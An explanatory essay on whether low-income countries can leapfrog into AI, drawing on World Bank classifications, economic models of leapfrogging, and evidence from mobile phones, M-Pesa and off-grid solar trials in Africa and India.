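# Can low-income countries leapfrog into frontier AI?

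## What would it mean for a low-income country to leapfrog in AI?

In economic development, leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one that richer countries used. The usual example is the telephone. Large parts of Africa never built landlines to every home, and people there went straight to mobile phones. Later, many who had never had a bank account began to keep and send money by phone, most famously through Kenya's M-Pesa. GZERO Media's *Will AI help or hurt Africa?* reported the hope that artificial intelligence (AI) might let poorer nations skip whole phases of development in the same way. Whether that hope is sound depends on which countries are meant and what they would skip.

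### Which countries

Every July the World Bank groups the world's economies by gross national income (GNI) per person, which is roughly the average amount a country's residents earn in a year, at home and abroad. A low-income country is now one whose GNI per person was at most $1,175 (about $3.20 a day) in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026). The lower-middle-income group extends from there to $4,635, and the upper-middle-income group to $14,375.

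The July 2026 list, *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), classifies 25 countries as low-income. Twenty-one are in sub-Saharan Africa, including Ethiopia, Malawi and Rwanda; the others are Afghanistan, North Korea, Syria and Yemen. Togo has just left the group. Its output per person (a slightly different measure from GNI) had reached about $1,400 while it still counted as low-income, according to Togo First's *Togo Nears Lower-Middle-Income Status as GDP Per Capita Reaches $1,400*. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) attributes Togo's move mainly to a census that cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%, which raised its estimated income per person.

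More than half of the world's population lived in low-income countries in 1987. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* puts today's share at under 10%.

This matters because much of the evidence offered about AI in "Africa" or "the developing world" comes from countries that are not low-income. Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and India are all lower-middle-income countries, and South Africa is upper-middle-income. More than half of the 48 economies that the World Bank counts in sub-Saharan Africa are above the low-income line. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the largest single source on the subject, surveyed firms' use of AI in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, with the United States for comparison, but included no low-income country. It also reports that middle-income countries accounted for half of the traffic to the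 chatbot ChatGPT within six months of its launch, but that figure doesn't show how much people use it in low-income countries such as Chad.

The groups differ in ways that matter for AI. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) index that rates countries' readiness for AI from 0 to 1, based on factors such as digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. Advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. A result from Nairobi or Lagos may well apply to Malawi, but we need evidence that it does.

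### Skipping a stage and overtaking the leader

Economists also use the word leapfrogging in a more ambitious sense, in which a follower overtakes the leader. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers an explanation of why technological leadership passes from one nation to another, as it once passed from the Dutch to the English. A country that skips landlines gets telephones sooner and more cheaply than it otherwise would have, but it does not overtake other countries by doing so.

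Their model has two countries, called Britain and the United States, with workforces of equal size. Both grow food equally well. In manufacturing, a country becomes more productive as it gains experience with a given technology, though the gains shrink as the technology matures. The whole country shares this experience, because know-how spreads through personal contact and no firm can keep it to itself. Britain starts well ahead, so it makes all the manufactured goods, keeps learning and pays higher wages. Its lead grows as long as the technology stays the same.

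Then a new technology arrives. Given equal experience it would beat the old one, but nobody has any experience with it yet. For a British firm, surrounded by people who know the old methods thoroughly, switching would mean a fall in output per worker, so the firm stays put. An American firm pays lower wages and can live with lower productivity. Suppose British wages are double American ones. The new technology then pays in America as soon as it yields more than half of what a British worker turns out by the old method. In general, the follower moves in when

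A₂(0) / A₁ > w\* / w

where A₂(0) is productivity in the new technology with no experience, A₁ is the leader's present productivity in the old one, and w\*/w is the follower's wage as a fraction of the leader's. Once American firms have started, they learn fast, because they are on the steep early part of the curve while Britain is on the flat late part of its own. Eventually they overtake.

In the model, British firms may see this coming and still not switch early, because what one firm learns spills over to every firm in the country. Each does better to keep using the cheaper old method and let the others do the learning, so none of them starts. The historical example is 18th-century Holland, which was rich from shipping, banking and trade and took little interest in spinning cotton, while the somewhat poorer English did take an interest.

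According to Brezis and colleagues, leapfrogging happens only if four conditions hold. The wage gap must be large. The new technology must look unproductive to experienced producers. Their experience with the old technology must be of little use in the new one. Finally, the new technology must eventually be substantially better than the old.

Another assumption in the model matters a good deal for AI. Labour is the only input, and firms in either country can adopt the new technology on the day it appears, without buying a licence, importing a machine or needing an owner's permission. The paper contrasts this account with theories of competition between firms, in which a company fully controls whatever it invents.

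If leapfrogging means building advanced AI, the model gives poor countries little reason to expect they can do it. The wage gap exists, but the leaders are investing heavily in the new technology. The World Bank expects the biggest American AI companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Their long experience with chips, software and data centres presumably helps them greatly, and low wages in Malawi do not make chips cheaper there. Several companies also sell access to their best AI models without releasing the models themselves.

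The reasoning applies better to using AI. A hospital with three radiologists may sensibly turn down a scan-reading program that is a little worse than they are, but the same program could help a district clinic that has no radiologist. As in the 1993 mechanism, people with a good old method have less to gain from a mediocre new one, though here wages play no part and the clinic doesn't overtake anyone.

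### How people get at a model

What a country would need to leapfrog in AI depends on how models are built and how users access them. An AI model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that encode what it has learned. Training sets these weights from data before the model is released. For the most capable models, training requires enormous amounts of compute, meaning the processing power of chips and the machines around them. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so it loses that status once enough better models appear.

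Inference is running the finished model to respond to a request. When a nurse types a question into a phone, for example, software splits the text into tokens, which are often only parts of words, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. Processing each token takes a little compute, and providers commonly bill by the token. The developer therefore pays for training before anyone uses the model, while the cost of inference continues for as long as people use it and grows with the number of questions.

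In most cases the model runs on a company's computers, often in another country, and the nurse's app sends requests to it through an API (application programming interface). The clinic doesn't need a powerful computer, but it does need a working internet connection and money to pay the bill. It also depends on a supplier who can raise the price or end the service.

The alternative is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and fine-tune it, which means training it a bit further on local material. Well-known open-weight families include Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. The download may be free, but users have to find their own compute for inference.

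### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank describes three routes a country can take in AI: adopt existing tools, adapt them to local needs, or advance the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure that supports them.

Adopting means using an off-the-shelf tool, which may not suit local conditions. In the Bank's example from Nigeria, a medical AI system trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned norms that suit Los Angeles better than Lagos.

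Adapting is meant to deal with that. Rori, a mathematics tutor used in Ghana, runs by text message on basic phones and weak networks. The Bank expects adaptation to bring developing countries their biggest benefits. Adaptation costs far less than building a model from scratch, though it still takes some compute, data in local languages, and people who know both the software and the problem.

One of the Bank's examples of advancing is InkubaLM, which Lelapa AI trained from scratch in five African languages. Brookings describes it as a compact South African model designed for efficiency and for particular language tasks, so it is far from the frontier. The Bank's category combines training a model from scratch with training one of the best models in the world, though these are very different undertakings. Its other examples are Sarvam AI in India and the Falcon models in the United Arab Emirates,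 so none of the three comes from a low-income country.

The title question can therefore have different answers for adopting, adapting and advancing AI. A country that adopts AI might skip part of the long wait for enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers. A country that adapts AI skips the expense of creating a model but still has to collect the data and find the engineers. To advance AI, a country would have to do without the chips, data centres and research teams that the leading countries took decades to assemble, or buy them from abroad. Success in adopting AI would be very weak evidence that a country could advance it.

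The Bank's framework is also gradual. Countries are to adopt and adapt AI now and advance over time, with each step requiring more money and skill than the one before. Its example of patient progress is Malaysia, which assembled and manufactured chips for decades before a local company launched the country's first home-designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025. The leap the Bank envisions is in the results AI produces in clinics, in schools and on farms, and hardly at all in the technology itself.

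### Two views of the leap

In the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), chief economist Indermit Gill calls AI a lifeline that developing economies should seize, and the Bank suggests they could use it to do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The argument is that poor countries have too few doctors, agronomists and capable officials, and training more can take generations. AI can supply some of that expertise by text message or voice call. It can do so cheaply because companies elsewhere have already paid for the expensive part of developing it, and small models adapted to one narrow task will often be enough.

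Others share this hope but attach conditions. In Reuters' *IMF chief urges developing nations to accelerate AI adoption*, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva compared an AI leap to the earlier success with mobile payments, but said countries would have to move fast and expand their electricity supply. *Elumelu calls AI Africa’s next leap at IMF, World Bank meetings* (Ojoko, 2025) reports that the Nigerian banker Tony Elumelu thinks AI could drive Africa's next big transformation if capital and digital skills come first.

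Doubters think leapfrogging depends mostly on those conditions. To be useful, AI needs complements such as power, phones, skills, data, credit and functioning institutions, and poor countries are short of them. The best-known doubter is Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank and Gill's boss. *World Bank Chief 'Not Certain' Developing Nations Can Leapfrog With AI* (Harris, 2025) dates his remarks on the subject to October 2025. Asked whether developing countries could leap into AI as Africa had leapt into mobile money, Banga replied, "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me." GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI* quotes this reply, but its headline overstates it as flat disbelief.

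Banga explained his reasons more fully in Singapore in May 2026, in the World Bank's *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*. He said large models need a lot of computing power, electricity and data, and people who know how to use them, and that very few emerging markets have all four. He had told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that India and China were perhaps the only exceptions outside the developed world. But he is enthusiastic about what he calls small AI, such as an app that lets a farmer in Uttar Pradesh point an old phone at a diseased leaf and learn which treatment to buy.

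Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, goes further in his GovInsider article. He argues that mobile money spread because there was no old banking system in the way, whereas the obstacle in AI is a shortage of inputs that a handful of American and Chinese firms control. Having no old system to replace does not ease that shortage. He does see an opportunity in governance, where a country can design its digital identity and payment systems from scratch.

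Neither Gill nor Banga thinks most developing countries should try to build frontier models now. It is less clear how far cheap tools can get around missing complements, and the World Bank's own figures show that the gaps in sub-Saharan Africa are large. In 2024, 32% of rural schools there had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access, while 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. A tutor that works by text message gets around the missing internet, but it can't help a child who cannot read the messages.

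## How did mobile phones and mobile money spread in countries without landlines or banks?

Countries needed much more in place to leapfrog to mobile phones and mobile money than people commonly assume, and economists still disagree about how much mobile money helped the poor.

### Why mobile networks outran landlines

Sub-Saharan Africa has always had fewer than two fixed telephone lines per hundred people, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Mobile phones were at first a luxury there too. In 1999, only one Kenyan in a thousand had one, according to the World Bank. By 2015, the region had 747 million mobile subscriptions (Suri 2017, *Mobile Money*), or roughly three for every four people.

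Counting subscriptions somewhat exaggerates the spread, because many people carry two SIM cards. In *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?*, Batista and Vicente (2021) report 731 million active SIM connections at the end of 2016 but only 420 million individual subscribers. But whole households often share a phone, so counting subscribers leaves out some users.

Mobile networks spread where landlines had not mainly because they cost less. A landline company has to run a wire to every customer, and in a district of scattered farms each wire is long and carries few calls. A mobile mast serves everybody within several kilometres, so once it is built, each extra customer costs the company very little. Customers also pay for part of the system by buying their own handsets, and by the 2000s many poor households could afford a basic one, new or second-hand.

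Phone companies can't easily send monthly bills to people with no bank account, no credit record and perhaps no postal address, so they sold prepaid credit instead. Customers bought a scratch card at a shop and typed in its code to get credit for calls and texts. Selling the cards through shops removed the need for a complex billing system, according to the *Supplementary Materials for The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016). About 97% of mobile connections in Kenya and 98% in Tanzania were prepaid when Suri wrote her review.

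Competition and private investment also helped mobile phones spread. Most landlines belonged to state monopolies that had little money to invest and long waiting lists. But governments licensed several mobile operators, which competed for customers and raised their own capital, much of it abroad. In Mozambique, a low-income country, the state-owned operator Mcel competed with South Africa-based Vodacom from 2003, and the government also licensed a third, Vietnamese-backed company. By 2012, mobile signals reached 80% of Mozambique's population, but only about a quarter of the population subscribed.

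### What phones and fast internet changed

Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) is the best-known study of how phones affected poor people's incomes. It looks at sardine fishermen in Kerala, in southern India. Before they had phones, the fishermen usually sold their catch on their home beach, where there were sometimes too few buyers on a good day, while buyers a few miles along the coast went without. Mobile networks reached different stretches of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2001, which let Jensen compare places with and without a signal. Once fishermen could phone several markets from their boats, prices along the coast became similar, and the fishermen stopped throwing away fish, which had wasted 5 to 8% of the catch. Their profits rose by about 8%, and consumers paid about 4% less.

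*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), by Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen, examines how faster internet affected employment in 12 countries. When an undersea cable reaches the coast, only towns already on the land network get much faster connections. Hjort and Poulsen compared these towns with unconnected ones before and after the cables arrived, and found that employment rose in the connected towns without falling elsewhere. Less-educated workers gained too, although much of the growth was in more skilled occupations.

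The fishermen had nearly all the complements they needed to benefit from mobile phones. They already had boats, fish and buyers, and they needed no training to make a call.

### How M-Pesa works

Safaricom, Kenya's biggest mobile operator, launched M-Pesa in March 2007, when the World Bank still classed Kenya as a low-income country. Kenya has since become a lower-middle-income country.

Before M-Pesa, Kenyans were already using airtime to send money. Someone in the city would buy airtime and transfer it to a relative's phone, and the relative would sell it to a neighbour for cash, often at a small discount. Britain's aid ministry gave the multinational Vodafone £1 million to develop financial services by phone, and the 2005 pilot of M-Pesa was for borrowers from a microfinance lender. The team found that customers mostly wanted to send money to family and friends, and redesigned the product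 for that purpose.

CGAP's *Why Does M-PESA Lift Kenyans Out of Poverty?* gives the example of a son in Nairobi who sends money to his mother in a village. He first registers with an M-Pesa agent, which takes a few minutes and requires an identity document. He hands the agent cash. The agent, who has bought electronic money in advance, transfers the same amount of it to the son's account, and a text message confirms the transfer. The son then opens a menu on his phone, enters his mother's number and sends her the balance. She sells the electronic money to an agent near her for cash, minus a fee.

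Mobile money users in Kenya don't need a smartphone or a bank account. The country largely skipped bank branches, but its mobile money still depends on banks, because the cash behind everyone's balances sits in trust accounts at a few commercial banks.

Sending money by M-Pesa was much cheaper than taking it by bus. In 2008 the average transfer travelled 200 kilometres, according to a later review also called *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023). A bus ride that long cost about $5, and the M-Pesa fee was about 35 cents.

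M-Pesa's technology was fairly ordinary. Ignacio Mas, who has written a good deal about the service, called it "technologically merely good enough". Its agents made it useful. By 2014 Kenya had 110,000 of them, compared with 2,700 cash machines. Most were shopkeepers, chemists, tailors or petrol stations that added this to their usual trade. Each had to put up about $1,000 for a first stock of electronic money, and then keep enough cash and electronic money on hand, because an agent who runs out of cash can't pay anyone. Many rebalanced the two almost every day. The average Kenyan household lived 4.9 kilometres from the nearest agent in 2007 and 1.4 kilometres in 2015, when the nearest bank branch was still 6 kilometres away.

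Agents can also cheat customers. In Ghana, another lower-middle-income country, a study that Suri and colleagues describe found that agents overcharged in 27% of transactions and that women were more likely to be victims.

### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

The claim that mobile money reduced poverty comes mostly from one paper, Suri and Jack's *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*. They surveyed Kenyan households in 2008, 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014. They started with 3,000 households, but many moved away, especially in Nairobi, which the researchers dropped after 2011. The last round reached 1,608.

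Comparing users with non-users would have proved little, since the early users were richer and better educated to begin with. So Suri and Jack looked at how many agents each household gained within one kilometre between 2008 and 2010. In those years applications from would-be agents overwhelmed Safaricom, which knew little about where the applicants outside Nairobi were. Whether a family ended up with six new agents nearby or none was therefore, they argue, unrelated to how well the family was doing. They estimated

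yᵢⱼ = α + βΔAᵢⱼ + φXᵢⱼ + γⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here y is an outcome in 2014, such as the logarithm of consumption per person, for household i in location j, an area of about 3,000 households. ΔA is the number of agents the household gained, and X is the age and sex of the household head. γ captures what all households in a location have in common, and ε is the remaining variation. The main coefficient, β, is the effect of one more agent on y.

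Household consumption in 2014 was about 1.2% higher for each extra agent, and about 3.1% higher where a woman headed the household. A female-headed household that had gained six agents consumed about 18.5% more than one that had gained none, and was 9.2 percentage points less likely to be in extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than $1.25 a day.

The well-known figure of 194,000 Kenyan households lifted out of extreme poverty, or 2% of the total, is an extrapolation from a sample. Each additional mobile-money agent lowered a household's chance of extreme poverty by 0.7 percentage points, and the average household gained 4.7 agents, which comes to about 3.3 points. Suri and Jack applied that reduction to the number of households in Kenya, leaving out Nairobi, the far north and a further 17% to allow for the families they had lost track of. They regard the result as a lower bound.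 Within the sample, a gain of five agents lifted about 64 households out of extreme poverty, according to MIT News' *Study: Mobile-money services lift Kenyans out of poverty*.

M-Pesa most likely reduced poverty by acting as a form of insurance. In earlier work with the same households, Suri and Jack found that after a setback such as a lost job or a failed crop, families without M-Pesa cut their consumption by 7% on average, while families with it did not cut back. Relatives and friends sent money to the families with M-Pesa, and more of it came from far away. A family that doesn't have to sell a goat or take a child out of school after a setback may well end up less poor over several years.

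The study has weaknesses, some visible in its own tables. Suri and Jack found no overall effect on the change in each household's consumption since 2008. Female-headed households gained, while male-headed ones, if anything, lost. Gubbins (2017), in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, suggests that money may have moved from male-headed to female-headed households, in which case M-Pesa would have helped people share income without much increasing it. Suri and Jack also estimate that 185,000 women switched to business or retail as their main occupation. That shift is not statistically significant after their correction for testing many outcomes at once, although the move out of farming is.

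Gubbins also points out that the sample overrepresented better-connected places. It left out locations that had no agent in 2008, and 64.5% of the original households were urban, more than double the national share. The study therefore compares households with more agents nearby to households with fewer, and provides little evidence about what happens when a remote village gets its first agent.

### The case against the 194,000

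Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, reject the finding altogether. They compare it to a 1998 study of small loans in Bangladesh, which helped persuade donors that microcredit cured poverty. By the time other researchers had largely discredited the study, lenders had spread microcredit around the world.

Their strongest objection is about displacement. If a woman uses M-Pesa to help her open a vegetable stall in a neighbourhood where people have no more to spend on vegetables than before, she takes customers from the stall down the road. Suri and Jack did not measure such losses, and their method could even count them as gains. They compare households within the same small area, so if a family with good access to M-Pesa prospers at the expense of a neighbour with poor access, the gap between the two widens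 and the estimated benefit grows.

Bateman and colleagues also object that the paper does not account for business failure, since nearly 46% of small Kenyan firms close within a year of opening. This objection seems weaker to me than it first looks, because the last survey recorded what households consumed in 2014, including any whose stalls had already failed.

Debt is a more serious matter. Since the early 2010s Kenyans have been able to borrow easily through M-Pesa, and one service, M-Shwari, had more than 15 million accounts by the time of the critique. Some people borrowed to gamble. In Suri and Jack's data, female-headed households with more agents nearby were slightly less likely to have taken a loan, but the last survey preceded most of the lending boom.

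The study used households that gained few agents as a comparison, so critics of its method are partly wrong to say that it has no control group. They also say that agents go where customers are richer. Suri and Jack tested for this using a separate rural survey and found that places that later gained many agents had not been better off in 2007. The one exception in their own data was that households that already had a bank account in 2008 went on to gain slightly more agents.

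Bateman and colleagues add that M-Pesa helps only people who know somebody with money to send. This fits evidence from Tanzania, where, after droughts and floods, mobile money protected the households that used it but did not help non-users in the same villages. The critics also suggest that the researchers may have skewed their results to please their funders, who included the Gates Foundation, but offer no evidence.

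In Business Daily's *Why criticism of fintechs' role in war on poverty is totally misplaced*, George Nyabuga of the University of Nairobi defended the study against an earlier newspaper article by Bateman. He stressed that the study had passed peer review and challenged Bateman to produce his own data, but he did not address displacement. On balance, the insurance effect looks well supported, but the figure of 194,000 looks much less reliable.

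### Trials in poorer countries

Randomised trials outside Kenya had similar results. Batista and Vicente ran one in 102 villages in southern Mozambique, where people who wanted to send money home often paid a bus driver about 20% to carry it. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, their team recruited and trained a mobile money agent, explained the service through community theatre and meetings, and helped people register and try it. In the first year, 76% of the people they helped used the service at least once.

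About six months after the launch, floods hit 69% of the villages in the study. Mobile transfers to the households jumped to six or seven times their previous monthly peak. Flooded households in villages with mobile money spent about 44% more than those in villages without it, and families with access went hungry less often. Consumption hardly changed in households that were not flooded. Neither overall savings nor business activity rose. Farming declined because more people moved away, presumably since they could now easily send money back.

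Suri and colleagues review other trials in countries that are low-income today, and the results were mixed. In northern Uganda, mobile money cut the share of households with very low food security from 62.9% to 47.2%. In Niger, families who received drought aid by phone ate a more varied diet than those who received cash by hand, but few used mobile money for anything else. Afghan employees who received their wages by phone were no better off, though their employer saved money. Small traders in Malawi used their accounts mainly to save, with no clear benefit to their businesses.

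VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* concludes from the Ugandan trial that putting agents in villages is not enough to get people to use mobile money. The Mozambican villagers also had the theatre, the meetings and someone to show them how to use the service.

### Where mobile money stalled

A lack of banks was not enough for mobile money to spread. In Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country where many adults had no bank account, only 9% of adults had taken up mobile money by the early 2020s, compared with 67% in Kenya. By one count, Nigeria had 3,567 mobile money agents and 4,989 bank branches, while Tanzania had 45,429 agents and 579 branches.

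The spread of mobile money depended largely on regulation. Nigeria's central bank at first kept phone companies from running mobile money themselves, even though they already had airtime sellers in every town. Kenya's banks lobbied for the central bank to regulate M-Pesa as a bank, but the central bank audited the service, found few problems and let it continue. As a result, customers could open an M-Pesa account in minutes, while a bank account might take weeks. In 2010, Kenya's central bank also allowed banks to use shops as agents.

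South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, had mobile money before Kenya did. Vodacom launched M-Pesa there in 2010 in partnership with a bank, and closed it in 2016. Most South African adults already had bank accounts, and cash machines were common, so M-Pesa offered them much less than it had offered Kenyans whose alternatives were to send cash with a bus driver or make a long journey to deliver it.

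Safaricom's size also helped, since a payment service is more useful when nearly everyone you know is on the same network. Suri and colleagues warn that it is hard to prove which of these factors mattered most. But Nigeria also had a gap in banking, and for years it lacked the agents to fill it with mobile money. That makes it harder to accept Mohamed Shareef's view, in GovInsider, that mobile money spread because no old banking system stood in the way.

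### What stayed imported, and who made the money

Kenya's handsets and network equipment came almost entirely from foreign manufacturers, and using them did not teach the country to make them. M-Pesa grew out of a British company's project, for which Kenya supplied the agents, the customers and a tolerant regulator. In the World Bank's terms, Kenya adopted mobile phones and helped adapt them for mobile money, but did not advance the underlying hardware.

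A good share of the profit went abroad. In 2019 Vodafone owned 40% of Safaricom, the Kenyan government 35%, and smaller, mainly foreign investors the rest, according to Bateman and colleagues. Safaricom made a record profit of $620 million that year across all its businesses, including M-Pesa. Bateman and colleagues call this "digital mining" and compare it to the colonial extraction of minerals. The comparison leaves out what customers saved on every transfer and what agents earned in commission. The Kenyan state also received more than a third of any dividend.

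Kenya also kept some power over the business. The interest on M-Pesa's trust accounts has to go to charity. In 2018 the government moved to tax mobile transfers at 2% to help pay for universal health care, over Safaricom's objections. It could do that because the company, its masts and its agents were all in Kenya.

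## What did off-grid solar achieve, and when does leapfrogging work?

Off-grid solar is the third technology that people commonly call a leapfrog, after mobile phones and mobile money. Where the grid hasn't arrived, a household can make its own power with a small panel and a battery. ESMAP and GOGLA's *Off-Grid Solar Market Trends Report 2026* (2026), written by a World Bank energy programme and the industry's trade association, counts 149 million people who used affiliated companies' products in 2025. In randomised trials, solar lamps saved people money on kerosene, but in most of the trials they did little or nothing for incomes.

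### From a lamp to a village grid

Manufacturers rate solar panels by the watts they produce in full sun. GOGLA's *Global Off-Grid Solar Market Report* (2026) gives the affiliated companies' sales by kit size.

| Kit | Panel | What it typically runs | Sold in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | up to 3 watts | One light, and sometimes a phone charger | 5.05 million |
| Multi-light system | 3–10 watts | Several lights and a phone charger | 2.65 million |
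| Small home system | 11–20 watts | A few lights, a phone charger and a radio | 1.57 million |
| Larger home system | over 20 watts | The same, plus a fan or a television | 0.94 million |

These companies made an estimated 29% of all sales of such kits in 2023, so the whole market is much larger. But the 10.2 million kits sold in 2025 had a combined capacity of only 143 megawatts, or about 14 watts each. One mid-sized gas-fired power station can produce more than that, including at night. The companies sold only 3,908 refrigeration units that year.

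A mini-grid connects a village to a shared set of panels and batteries. Mini-grids vary widely in size, and so in how much power people get. Some supply each home with two bulbs and a phone charger. Others can support small businesses. *Socio-economic impacts of energy access through off-grid systems in rural communities* (Babalola, Daramola and Iwarere, 2022) surveyed 83 such businesses in one Nigerian village.

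### Paying by the week

Many households can't pay for a home solar system all at once, so companies sell systems on pay-as-you-go terms, which Lang (2026) describes in *Using Price Incentives to Bound Welfare from Pay-as-You-Go Solar Electricity*. The customer makes a small down payment, and the company installs the panel, battery, lights and charger. The company adds a flat fee to the price of everything and converts the total into a price per day. The customer then buys days of access by mobile money. When the days run out, the company switches the system off remotely, and the customer can't use even the power already in the battery until the next payment. If the customer goes a long time without paying, the company takes the system back.

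Remote lock-out lets a company lend to people with no credit record, without sending a debt collector to every remote farm. Mobile money makes it worthwhile to collect payments of a dollar or less. Pay-as-you-go solar therefore built on an earlier leapfrog, and would be much harder to run in a country without mobile money. Half of the kits that GOGLA counted in 2025 were pay-as-you-go, the highest share so far. Repayment rates have risen from just over 80% in 2021 to about 90%, according to ESMAP and GOGLA, but the companies still lose money in most of the countries where they operate.

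Lang, an economist at the World Bank, used an experiment from 2018 and 2019 to estimate how much customers value solar power. A solar company randomly picked 800 existing customers, half in Rwanda, a low-income country, and half in Kenya, a lower-middle-income one. For seven or eight months, any of them who bought at least four weeks of access in a month got one or two extra days free. This was in effect a price cut, so their response showed how much more power people wanted at a lower price.

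On average, users bought no more than before. The heaviest users bought 6 to 7% more. From their response, Lang calculates that the system was worth at least $19 a month more to them than they paid for it in Kenya, and at least $4 a month more in Rwanda. Lighter users benefited much less.

The customers were also better off than their neighbours, at least in Rwanda, and the prices help to explain why. A week of access there cost about 900 francs, while three-quarters of rural households spent about 200 francs or less a week on candles, batteries and phone charging. For the median rural household without electricity, five days of access a week would have cost nearly 11% of its total spending. The gap was much smaller in Kenya, where access cost 140 shillings and the comparable spending was 110. Pay-as-you-go spreads the cost of a system over time, but the customer still has to pay all of it.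 ESMAP and GOGLA estimate that about a third of households without electricity could comfortably afford an entry-level system on these terms, and another third could afford one with difficulty.

### Less kerosene

The best-supported benefit of solar lamps is that people buy less kerosene. In *A First Step up the Energy Ladder?*, Grimm, Munyehirwe and colleagues studied 300 households in 15 remote Rwandan villages. In December 2011 they gave a random half of the households a kit worth about $30, with a one-watt panel, a lamp, a phone charger and a radio. The kit just reaches the bottom tier of the United Nations' scale of electricity access, on which an ordinary grid connection is Tier 3. Six months later these households were spending almost 70% less on kerosene. They spent 4% of their budget on energy other than cooking fuel, compared with 7% for the other half.

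*Decreasing Emissions by Increasing Energy Access?* (Rom, Pomeranz and Günther, 2024) reports a trial with about 1,400 households, run through 20 rural schools in western Kenya in 2015 and 2016. Some families got a basic lamp free, and others got a voucher to buy one for $4, $7 or the full price of $9. Another group got a free, larger lamp worth $24 that could also charge a phone, and 400 families got nothing. Owning a lamp cut kerosene use by half. The basic lamp saved a family about $1.30 a month and paid for itself in nine months.

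Everyone took a lamp when it was free, but only 70% bought one at $4 and 31% at $9. People who got a lamp for free used it as much as buyers did, which weakens the common argument that the poor don't value what they get for free.

The savings were smaller in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. India is a lower-middle-income country, but few homes in the study district had electricity. *Does basic energy access generate socioeconomic benefits?* (Aklin, Bayer and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,281 households in 81 communities for about a year. In 50 communities chosen at random, the study's partner, a company that built small village grids, offered to build one if at least ten households would pay 100 rupees a month (about $1.67) for two lights and phone charging. It built grids in 21 of them, and only about one household in seven across the 50 subscribed.

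Where the company built a grid, households spent 47 to 49 rupees less a month on black-market kerosene. This saving was half the subscription fee, so a typical subscriber probably paid more for light than before, though the light was better.

### More income, but mainly in Tanzania

In India, Aklin and colleagues found no sign that, in the villages with grids, people started more businesses, women worked more or children studied more. Their estimates for savings and household spending were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gain. In Rwanda, adults with the kit spent slightly more time earning, but the difference could easily be chance. Grimm and colleagues had not expected much, because nearly everyone in these villages was a subsistence farmer with hardly any other work available. Kenyan pupils with lamps did more homework but got no better test scores. That result is a little uncertain,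 since some pupils without lamps studied at the homes of friends who had better light.

In Tanzania, by contrast, owning a solar lamp for a year raised household income by about 25% and adults' paid work by about 40 minutes a day. *The impacts of rural electrification on labour supply, income, and health* (Aevarsdottir, Barton and Bold, 2017) reports these results from a lottery among parents at 60 schools. Tanzania was then a low-income country and is now lower-middle-income. Parents drew vouchers for 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% off a lamp that cost about $37 and could charge a phone. About 60% took the lamp at half price and 90% took it when it was free. Because the discounts were random and affected who took a lamp, the researchers could use them to estimate the effect of owning one.

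The lamp may have done so much more in Tanzania because it let people do chores in the evening and go out to work during the day, which helps only where there is paid work. The income gains were mostly in households where the person surveyed had finished primary school and so presumably had better jobs open to them. The phone charger probably mattered too. Two-thirds of lamp owners in Tanzania charged their phones with it, compared with about a tenth of the households that received the Rwandan kit. A working phone makes it easier to find work and get paid, and lamp owners also kept about twice as much in their mobile money accounts. Selling phone charging to neighbours explains little of the gain, since only 46 of 760 owners did so.

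The 25% figure may also be too high. Aevarsdottir and colleagues calculate that the extra hours, at a local shop wage, would be worth about 165,000 shillings a year. That is roughly two months of an average household's income, which would explain a rise of about a sixth. When they measured income on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to very high earners, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

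Across the research, off-grid power has a very small effect on income. Yavuz, Ravat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 evaluations in *Improving Energy Access, Climate and Socio‐Economic Outcomes Through Off‐Grid Electrification Technologies*, 13 of which had comparable figures for income. The average gain was 0.06 standard deviations, or 6% of the typical spread in income between households. They rated all but two of these studies as having a high risk of bias, and the results of the other two alone do not rule out an effect of zero. Off-grid power had no overall effect on the time people spent in paid work. Lamps with phone chargers did increase it, but only three studies tested them.

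The industry estimates that its products generated $28 billion in additional income and savings over 15 years. The trials provide much stronger evidence for the savings, which come from spending less on kerosene, than for the additional income.

### Enough power for a phone, but not for a factory

Small solar systems reached many homes quickly. GOGLA reports strong growth in 2025 in the low-income countries of Burundi, Ethiopia, Madagascar, Malawi and Uganda, but Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia, which are not low-income, still account for 47% of home-system sales in sub-Saharan Africa. The equipment lasts fairly well. In one survey, 95% of pay-as-you-go customers said their system still worked after four years or more, but only 36% of those who had a fault were satisfied with the repair or replacement.

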